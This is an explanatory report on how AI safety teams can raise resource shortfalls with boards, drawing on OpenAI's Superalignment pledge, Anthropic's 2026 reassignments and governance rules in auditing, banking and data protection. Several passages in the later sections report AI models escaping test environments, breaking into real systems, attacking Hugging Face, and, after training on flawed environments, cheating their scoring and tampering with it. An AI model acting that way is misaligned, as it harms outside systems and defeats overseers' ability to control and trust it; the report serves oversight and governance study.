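# How AI safety teams can report resource shortfalls to boards and oversight bodies

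## What is an unmet resource need, and who can act on it?

Companies that build advanced AI models employ safety teams to find out what harm a model could do and to reduce it. These teams test models for dangerous abilities, work on making them behave as intended, and protect and monitor them in use. They seldom control their own chips, staff, budget or deadlines. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, decides these when dividing the company's resources among all its departments.

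Suppose a company has announced that it will test every new model for skill at cyberattacks before release. The safety team works out that a sound test means letting the model attempt several hundred long tasks, many more than once, and asks for two weeks on a block of the company's AI chips. The executive in charge of the chips offers three days, because they are also needed to train the next model and serve customers. The release date will not change, so the team can either run a small part of the test properly or run all of it badly. The gap between what the team needs for the test and what it has is a shortfall, and only someone with more authority than the team can close it.

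### How resources run short

At a large developer, a shortage of computing power ("compute") is mostly a matter of priorities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that splits its compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait for better models. Which option involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers stand to gain once the frontier work is finished.

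Under Gan's baseline assumptions, taking compute from customers and using it early cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting estimate. The starting probabilities are assumed, so these results don't measure the real danger. But the team with its three days faces a problem with the same structure, in which someone else is using the chips and a person with authority over both users has to choose between them.

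Teams can also run short of time to test a model before release. Much of the public evidence comes from outside evaluators, who work for separate organisations and take what access a developer offers, so it is only a rough guide to conditions in-house. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some of them say they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most such tests. A larger budget can't buy more time, so either the team has to start earlier or the release has to be delayed.

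A team may have access to a model but still be unable to test it adequately. Axios found that outside testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which they quickly reach. A team inside a company may be able to use only the public version of the model, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. Its tests will then measure refusals and reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. A team may also test the wrong thing if it lacks the results of earlier tests or the instructions under which the model will run.

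A team can run short of money when a test needs something the company doesn't own. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

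A shortage of staff is harder to see because the test may still produce a score. Somebody has to read the results and notice where a software bug or a needless refusal made the model fail. If nobody has time to do this, the model looks less capable than it is, which falsely reassures the company.

### Wanting more, failing a task, breaking a promise

A team has a resource shortfall only if it lacks what it needs to do the work management has assigned to it. If a research group can do its assigned work but would like twice as many chips to explore a promising method, that request belongs in the yearly budget.

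When management has assigned a task but withheld the resources to do it, the team can compare an estimate of what the task requires with a record of what it received. Management can respond honestly by finding the resources, moving the deadline, or narrowing the task and accepting that it will know less. A board might reasonably leave that choice to the executives unless the risk is grave.

The position changes again if the company has publicly committed to doing the task. Most large developers have a safety framework, a public policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and the company in the example publicly promised to run its cyber test. Management can no longer shrink the task quietly, because customers, investors and governments may be relying on it. Directors are also responsible for supervising whether the company keeps its promises, and some boards help decide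 what those promises are. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that Anthropic's board has to approve changes to that company's framework. Directors would need expertise to judge whether a research group deserves more chips, but even one with no technical training can spend an afternoon comparing a published commitment with what the team was able to do.

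Schuett gives directors another reason to look closely. Some frameworks commit the company to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and a test run with too little compute makes that conclusion easier to reach.

This ordering ranks needs by the strength of their claim on a board's attention, not by the danger of leaving them unmet. The research group with the promising method may matter more to safety in the long run than one missed test, but it can't point to a promise the company has broken. The strength of a claim also depends on how the promise was worded. If the company promised only to "evaluate" its models, three days of testing may technically satisfy the policy. One remedy is to write resources into the framework. A model framework from METR (2025), an organisation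 that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has a separate heading for resource allocation.

### Who can do what

The team's own manager can reorder its work, borrow compute from a neighbouring team and pass the request up, but usually can't take chips from another department, whereas the chief executive can. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment (making models act as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely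 more than a few months apart. He also says that no safety incident prompted it. This is the company's own account, but it shows how much time and staff management can free up when it decides to.

The EU code divides a company's leadership into an executive function, which sets strategy and runs the business from day to day, and a supervisory function, which oversees the executives' decisions. The board supervises, so a safety team should not expect it to allocate chips. Directors can ask why the team got three days and insist on an answer. Acting together, they can instruct the chief executive to find the compute or to hold the release until the test is done, and they can replace the chief executive if they lose confidence.

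A release may not come before a board at all. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for Anthropic's board to make such decisions. A board may therefore have the power to delay a release but no procedure that prompts it to consider doing so.

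Some developers have another oversight body above or beside the board. A trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. For the team in the example, the committee could stop the release this week, while the trust would work slowly through the directors it appoints. Frazier calls the trust arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of the trustees. Stokel-Walker also cautions that a body with the legal right to intervene may not use it.

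Regulators can investigate a company from outside. The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amodei has proposed that regulators also be able to block releases and even internal training where they judge the risk unacceptable, but a government would have to legislate for this.

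People higher up therefore have less precise control over a shortfall. A manager can reassign a few hundred hours of chip time within days. A regulator can establish months later that the test was too small, or keep the model off the market, but it cannot change the company's computing schedule. Most shortfalls are best resolved at lower levels, and the higher levels matter mainly when the people below them have refused to act.

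### Why the board may not hear of it

In the example, the directors may never learn about the three days. Non-executive directors, who hold no management post, work part-time and rely on the executives for information. Schuett warns that the executives might tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (its agents) carry out the work and know how it went. The problem is worse than usual when the board needs to hear about resources, because the executives who report on the test also decided what resources it would get.

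A board can miss a shortfall even when nobody lies to it. A slide that reads "cyber evaluation complete" may be true even if the test included only a tenth of the planned attempts, and any summary for a short meeting leaves out nearly all the detail. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* uses the term "information asymmetry" for the difference between the information management has and what it presents to the board, and argues that boards are unlikely to take more initiative unless they have relevant information when they need it.

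A resource shortfall is harder for directors to question than a falling share price or a late product, because it consists of work that did not happen. A director who has read that the evaluation is complete has little reason to ask how many attempts the team had to drop. Board Agenda's *Why do most boards work well* concedes that executives sometimes withhold information deliberately, but argues that this information gap also makes outside directors useful, because they are then expected to question and challenge managers. That seems right for matters the directors can see.

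Directors also cannot count on an independent check to catch the omission. Developers commission outside tests of particular model abilities and obtain security certificates, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that such checks extend to a company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

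### Three routes to the board

News of a shortfall can reach directors by a standing report, by escalation or through a speak-up channel.

A standing report goes to the board on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything is wrong. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes one such reporting line, from a chief risk officer to the board's risk committee. If that officer's quarterly report listed the tests planned and completed, with the resources requested and granted, the three days would appear in a table without anyone having to make an accusation. But a quarterly report would probably come too late for a team whose model is released in nine days.

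Escalation means passing an unresolved problem to a higher level of authority by a set procedure. In the example, the team's manager might have two working days to reach agreement with the executive who controls the chips. If they can't agree, the request goes to the chief executive and, after two more days, to the chair of the board's risk committee. At each level, someone with the authority can supply the compute, postpone the release or sign a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a known risk. Because the request travels through the people who turned it down, the last step depends on direct access, a written right to address the board without management's permission. Such procedures can also come to exist only on paper. Gomez and colleagues include them among the things an internal auditor could examine, and rate such audits as cheaper and less disruptive than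 audits of the models themselves.

A speak-up channel is a confidential or anonymous way to report suspected breaches or dangers inside the company. Schuett suggests that internal audit, a unit that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board, could serve as the contact point, and imagines an engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them for objecting to a release. The equivalent for resources would be a tester whose manager tells them to record an unfinished test as finished. The channel works well when staff are afraid to speak openly or someone is concealing a problem. It is a poor fit for an ordinary dispute over chips, such as when a team openly asks for two weeks and receives three days. Nothing is hidden in that case, and a confidential report would turn a disagreement about priorities into an allegation against a colleague.

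## What has happened when AI safety teams lacked resources?

OpenAI's Superalignment team asked openly for chips, and by several accounts executives repeatedly refused. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, and promised a fifth of its computing power to that work. It closed the team ten months later. Much of the detail comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes part of it.

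### The promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. It also planned to train some models to misbehave deliberately, to check that its methods would detect the misbehavior. This work needs a great many chips, so the offer of compute was central to the plan.

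The company worded the offer in two ways. Its opening lines announced the team and then promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which a reader would take to mean that the team was getting the compute. Further down, the company said the same share would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its main research bet, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. A reader could conclude from this later passage that the team would share the compute with others.

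Leike shortened the promise further on Twitter, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). That phrase leaves out both the cut-off date and the four years, which probably helps explain why people came to remember the pledge as a fifth of everything OpenAI had.

In a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that "it was a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some researchers stayed partly because of the pledge.

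### The refusals

The fullest account of what the Superalignment team received came out in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. They told him that OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it revised every quarter, and that the team's share never came close to 20%. Between budget rounds, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, which was extra chip capacity for new projects, but senior people routinely rejected the team's applications.

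These sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, so the public account of who refused the requests relies on one side's memory.

The team still did some of its work. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

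Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's vote and then took him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said he had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win an argument about chips. If they are right, the team's supply of compute depended more on his influence than on a public promise.

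Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Tech Brew's figures come from the same investigation, so they aren't independent confirmation. Some of the four may also be among Kahn's half-dozen sources, so the two reports may have fewer than ten sources between them.

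The age of the chips matters because an old chip does less calculation in an hour than a new one. A team with older chips could hold 2 percent of a company's chips and have much less than 2 percent of its computing power. The researchers believed management was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this and offers no percentage of its own in the passage that thezvi reproduces.

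### The resignation and the company's replies

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's announcement that he was leaving. He gave his reasons in public posts under his own name, and these are the strongest evidence that the team was short of resources. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote in a passage Kahn quotes, and he said the research was getting harder and harder to do. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". Compute was one of several grievances, and he gave no figure for it.

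OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The company presented this as a way to bring safety researchers into its wider research group, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers inside a large group may find it easier to get time on its best machines, but they also lose their own budget line, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they are short of resources.

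Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also described a shift from theoretical work on how to make future models safe to more testing of models under development. A company with this view of safety work might sincerely think that a team studying future systems needs fewer chips, though OpenAI had promised otherwise a year earlier.

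That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honour its 20 percent pledge and, if it wasn't honouring it, what share of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep its promise. In BNN Bloomberg's (2024) summary, the promise was now to allocate 20 percent of the company's computing resources to "safety-related research over multiple years".

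"Safety-related research" is a much wider category than the one in the 2023 announcement, which described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. That team no longer existed by the time Kwon wrote. If OpenAI may count the existing efforts too, it can meet the pledge without giving any more chips to the problem the pledge was made for.

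### Why nobody could enforce it

One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. The amount could vary widely depending on the method, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of chip time on the day of the pledge. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company grows quickly and uses 250 units in the third year, the team's 5 units are 2 percent of that year's use, while a fifth would be 50 units.

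An executive who hands over the 5 units can correctly say that the company is keeping its word, even though a researcher who receives them can also correctly say that the problem gets 2 percent of the compute. Kahn's source mentioned other possible readings of the promise, which the table applies to the same invented company.

| How the company reads the pledge | Units owed in year three | Share of the 250 units used |
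| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 in the fourth | 1 | 0.4% |
| 5 units a year for four years | 5 | 2% |
| A fifth of the original 100 units, every year | 20 | 8% |
| A fifth of whatever the company uses that year | 50 | 20% |

The last reading is popular, but it is inconsistent with the words "secured to date". The other three fit the text more or less well, and the largest amount they imply is twenty times the smallest.

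The figure of 1 to 2 percent therefore doesn't prove by itself that OpenAI broke its promise. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, but that doesn't prove it either. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, the team would have received only about 4 of the 20 units in ten months, so it could have been far below 20 percent and still on schedule.

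But the generous explanation requires the company's compute use to have grown very fast. For 5 units a year to be only 1 or 2 percent of use, the company would have to be using 250 to 500 units a year. Within the ten months the team existed, use would have had to reach two and a half to five times everything the company had secured at the time of the pledge. It seems more likely that the team had received less than it was due even on the modest reading, unless management meant to deliver most of the compute near the end of the four years, which run until July 2027.

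Management's reported conduct also counts against the generous explanation. Farrow and Marantz write that when Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had believed that the company was on schedule, she could have shown him the schedule.

The pledge did not set a yearly minimum, name a recipient or specify a type of chip, so the team could not point to a date on which OpenAI had missed it. A list of the experiments the team had dropped for lack of chips would still have shown a shortfall, however the 20 percent was interpreted.

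### Did the board know?

None of these accounts mentions anyone telling OpenAI's board about the refused requests. Leike complained to Murati, who had helped make the decisions he was complaining about, according to Kahn's sources. The published story of his complaint ends with her answer.

Sutskever sat on the board while he was leading Superalignment, so if the shortage really began at the start, he was well placed to know about it. The accounts don't show that he told the other directors. He sent fellow directors some seventy pages of internal messages in 2023, but thezvi describes them as a case against Altman and Brockman running the company and mentions nothing in them about chips. Sutskever stepped down from the board after Altman's return, which left the team with no leader on it.

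In another episode, according to Farrow and Marantz, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Tasha McCauley, a fellow director of Helen Toner's, heard of it when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". This episode involved a missed review rather than a lack of budget, but a missed review is simpler to report than a series of rejected requests for chip time, and a director still learned of it only by chance.

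Fear may explain why the public heard so late. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it publicly. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. These agreements restricted public criticism by people who had left, so they don't explain why current staff would not have gone to the board. Staff may simply have had no obvious place to take such a problem, since the board set up its Safety and Security Committee only after the team had gone.

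### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again two years later. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, according to a Wired report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). His departure followed OpenAI's decision to combine the leadership of research and safety. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

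Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the reasons in a memo that Wired saw. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so coordinating safety work was harder than ever. In an on-the-record statement, he said that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In the quoted passages he describes a coordination problem and doesn't say that the safety teams lacked people or chips, though shorter release cycles can leave testers with too little time.

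The new reporting line could help or hurt a safety team with a shortfall. An executive who runs both research and safety may be able to settle a dispute over staff or chips in an afternoon, when two departments might have argued for weeks. But if she decides against the safety team, the disagreement can end with her, because nobody above her has to choose between two departments. The chief executive may see only a single agreed plan.

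A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the team closed at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI said it was streamlining, as Dent (2026) also reports in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

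OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The company gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Constantin conceded that she should have asked for comment before publishing and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

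Both sides agree that senior specialists now lead the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Adnkronos' Italian news article *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves, which is consistent with either account.

The dispute matters for resources because someone has to add up each team's needs. If the cyber group is short of testers and the biology group is short of chips, each leader sees one modest problem, and only someone who sees both can tell the board that the company is falling behind on catastrophic risk as a whole. Constantin worried that no single team had that overall view any longer, while OpenAI's account was that Jain would have it. Neither account shows that the work lost resources. To find out,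 a director would need staff numbers and compute budgets from before and after July.

In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### Anthropic moves its engineers

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved people to its protective work after noticing that the work was falling behind. Anthropic published it on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, but the largest reassignment had started well before that disclosure. In early April the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's newest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous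 AI agents on a scale that the old access controls could not handle.

The security team then directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research when necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

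Anthropic also admits to a shortfall in the same period. Its models learn partly by practising on automatically scored tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. If a task is flawed, a model can learn to cheat the scoring instead of doing the work. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and staff could not filter or fix the faults as fast as they appeared.

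Management responded by reducing how much needed checking. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and restored them only after repairs. Even so, it later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. The company suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the break-ins it disclosed in July.

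To see what unchecked training environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments that were known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic chose the flawed environments deliberately and ran the test itself, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from an ordinary backlog of unchecked environments. But it does give a board some reason to care about a shortage of people to check them, which would otherwise look like a minor quality-control problem.

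The contrast with Superalignment is real, but security work is easier to fund because it serves the business directly, protecting Anthropic's models from theft and its customers' data from exposure. Superalignment was asking for chips to study systems that did not yet exist. Former insiders described OpenAI's refusals, whereas Anthropic described its own reassignment of engineers and could choose what to include. It doesn't say whether anyone had asked for the engineers earlier and been refused, or whether its board took part in the decision. These two companies also can't represent Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, where budgets and reporting lines may be quite different.

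Anthropic writes that it also overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran on its behalf. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. The break-ins it disclosed in July took place in an outside evaluator's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

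## How do auditing, banking and data protection protect the resources of those who check risk?

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI had a duty to tell the board when executives rejected the Superalignment team's requests for chips, although the head of internal audit at an insurance company does have a similar duty. Auditors, bank risk officers, data protection officers and compliance officers all check work that earns money for their employer, and they depend on that employer for salaries and staff. Rule-makers in each field have therefore had to decide how much control the people being checked may have over their checkers' budgets.

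### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, from payment approvals to computer security. Their professional rules are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, according to BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*. As a professional body, the institute can tell a chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, what they "must" do, but it has no authority over a company's directors, so it lists the directors' part as "essential conditions".

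The chief audit executive has a double reporting line, to the board and to a member of management, ideally the chief executive. The board approves the audit function's charter (the document that sets out its powers and duties), plan and budget, and authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal. The member of management handles daily administration, such as expenses and personnel matters. Auditors call the link to the board "functional" and the link to management "administrative".

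A board that meets a few times a year can't sign off an auditor's travel claims, so a manager has to. A senior manager also gives the auditor access to other executives and enough standing to challenge them. But a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer might also audit the treasury, which that officer runs. The Institute of Internal Auditors lists this among the situations that may impair independence.

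Pay is a weak point in the arrangement. The board gives "input" on the auditor's performance review and salary, but management conducts the review and sets the salary. An executive who dislikes an audit report would need the board's agreement to dismiss the auditor, but might not need it to cut the auditor's bonus.

The chief audit executive typically meets formally with the board at least once a quarter. The directors should also meet the executive without management at least once a year, and the institute considers quarterly private meetings leading practice. Every year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit function is still independent.

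The rules on resources depend on the audit plan. The chief audit executive assesses the company's risks, chooses which activities to audit, and works out the staff, skills and tools each audit needs, then compares these needs with what the audit function has. If they exceed it, the executive must develop a strategy for closing the gap and inform the board about "the impact of insufficient resources". Separate standards repeat the duty for money, staff and technology. The technology standard comes closest to a safety team's need for chips, since it covers cases where tools limit how well or how efficiently auditors can work.

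The board must therefore hear about the consequences of a shortfall as well as its cause. If a chief audit executive reports being four people short, the directors also need to know that nobody will examine the payment system this year, or that the review of the customer database will cover one country instead of six. They should then discuss a remedy with management. The institute can't force them to provide the money, but it makes it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know.

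The plan should also list the audits that the audit department would do next if it had more resources. Suppose the staff can do seven audits and the eighth on the list is a review of the company's data centres. Directors can then decide whether that review is worth its cost, which is much easier than deciding whether the department is big enough. A safety team could likewise list the tests or experiments it has dropped.

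A budget cut can also impair an audit function's independence. The institute's list of possible impairments includes a cut so deep that the function can no longer do what its charter requires, as well as pressure from management to suppress findings. The chief audit executive has to report such incidents to the board, even if another executive sees the cut as an ordinary saving.

The chief audit executive should still normally tell senior executives about private talks with the board, unless the talks concern misconduct by one of them. The chief audit executive should also normally raise disagreements with management first, so that the board gets an accurate account that includes management's view. If a disagreement could still stop the audit function from doing its job, the chief audit executive must give the directors the facts and let them decide whether to intervene.

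### Banking

Bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards in the Basel Committee, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts. The committee's current guidance, *Corporate governance principles for banks*, dates from 2015. Principle 6 calls for an independent risk management function under a chief risk officer, with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board" (Better Regulation, *Principle 6*, 2015). The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal (BIS, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*).

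National regulators decide much of what "sufficient" means. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began a programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and turned it into written guidelines in 2014. The 2023 edition of these heightened standards (OCC, 2023) applies to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, and to some smaller ones.

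The chief risk executive, who ranks one level below the chief executive, does the reporting and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee must approve this executive's appointment, removal and annual pay, so the protection goes further than the auditors' own standards. The risk unit reports to the board or the committee at least quarterly on how the bank's risks compare with its limits.

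The OCC also bars any executive of a "front line unit" from overseeing the risk unit. Front line units include those that bring in revenue, cut costs or help deliver products to customers. OpenAI's July 2026 arrangement, which put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, would be hard to reconcile with that rule if model research counts as front line work.

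If the risk unit and a front line unit disagree significantly about a risk, both the chief executive and the board should hear of it. If the risk unit disagrees with the chief executive, it should inform the board. It doesn't have to prove that the chief executive is wrong or has broken a rule, because the disagreement is reason enough to report. A safety team under a similar requirement could report that it considers three days of testing inadequate and that the chief executive disagrees.

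The guidance on resources is less direct. The risk unit should "maintain staffing levels required to carry out its role", although it may depend on others for the hiring budget. The guidance does not expressly say that the chief risk executive should inform the board when the unit has too few staff. But internal audit should tell the board's audit committee about significant failures by the risk unit to follow the bank's risk framework, which could include serious understaffing. Similarly, the risk unit should tell the chief executive and the board about significant cases in which a front-line unit, such as a lending department, has too few people to manage its own risks.

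Directors may discount a department head's report of a shortfall because they expect department heads to ask for more staff. A report from a colleague who gains nothing from a larger budget is harder to dismiss. An AI developer could use the same method by having someone outside the safety team check whether the team has enough testers.

According to CAalley, an accountancy website, India's central bank has said that the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit at Indian banks will report functionally to the board or one of its committees and administratively to the chief executive. They will meet the directors at least quarterly without senior management present, and the board or its committee will carry out their final performance review.

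The number of US banks under the heightened standards may soon fall sharply. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, while keeping the power to include smaller banks that are highly complex or unusually risky. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), the change is expected to reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The OCC's (2026) list of final rules published by early September 2026 does not include this change, though it does include the repeal of separate guidelines on recovery planning.

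American supervision is also moving away from checking procedures. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule on when examiners may formally criticise a bank. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) explains that, except for violations of law, examiners must now link such criticism to possible material harm to the bank's finances or to the deposit insurance fund. Lesser weaknesses become "observations", which the bank need not correct or take to its board. An examiner who finds a risk unit short of staff will probably need to show that the shortage could cause material financial harm before formally criticising the bank for it.

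### Data protection and compliance

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors their compliance. Under Article 38, the organisation must give the officer the resources necessary for the job, access to the data and the operations that use it, and the means to keep their expertise up to date. The officer reports directly to "the highest management level". The regulation doesn't set a timetable for reporting or define that phrase, which in some companies may mean the executives rather than the directors who supervise them.

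The organisation may not instruct the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so. It still chooses the officer and sets the salary, and the regulation alone does not rule out dismissal for unrelated reasons. Member states can give officers more protection. In its 2022 *Leistritz* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German law that lets an employer dismiss its officer only for a serious reason, as long as such a law does not undermine the regulation's aims.

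An underfunded data protection officer has no express duty to report the shortfall, but an employer that doesn't fix it is breaking the law. The maximum fine is 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but actual fines have been far smaller. In 2021, Luxembourg's data protection authority fined several organisations after auditing how they treated their officers, some of whom had too little time or staff for the job. The fines ranged from thousands to low tens of thousands of euros, and a large company could easily decide that this costs less than another employee.

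When the US Justice Department investigates a company, its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* helps prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. Under the September 2024 version, prosecutors ask whether compliance staff, who check that the company obeys the law, have a direct line to the board or its audit committee, how often they meet the directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. Prosecutors also ask how the compliance function compares with others in the company in pay, rank and resources.

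Prosecutors ask whether the company has ever refused requests for resources from compliance and control functions, and on what grounds. This question fits a safety team's situation almost exactly. Since 2024, they have also asked whether the company spends far more on technology for finding market opportunities than on technology for detecting risks. The department doesn't prescribe a ratio or require anyone to report a refusal when it happens. But an executive who may have to explain a refusal to a prosecutor has a reason to write down why they made it.

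If OpenAI had kept such a record for the "flex" compute that the Superalignment team applied for, the record would have listed each request, the decision, who made it and why. Directors could have read it without judging alignment research.

The four models differ most in who has to speak up and in how well the rules protect that person.

| Model | Must the person who is short of resources tell the board? | Who controls dismissal? | Who controls pay? |
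| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | Yes, including the effect on the audit plan | The board authorises it | Management, with the board's input |
| Bank risk management under the OCC | No express duty, though internal audit may have to report it | The board or its risk committee approves it | The board or its risk committee approves it |
| Data protection under the GDPR | No express duty, but the employer must supply what is necessary | The employer, but not as punishment for doing the job | The employer |
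| Compliance under the Justice Department's questions | No, but prosecutors may ask about refused requests | The company decides | The company decides |

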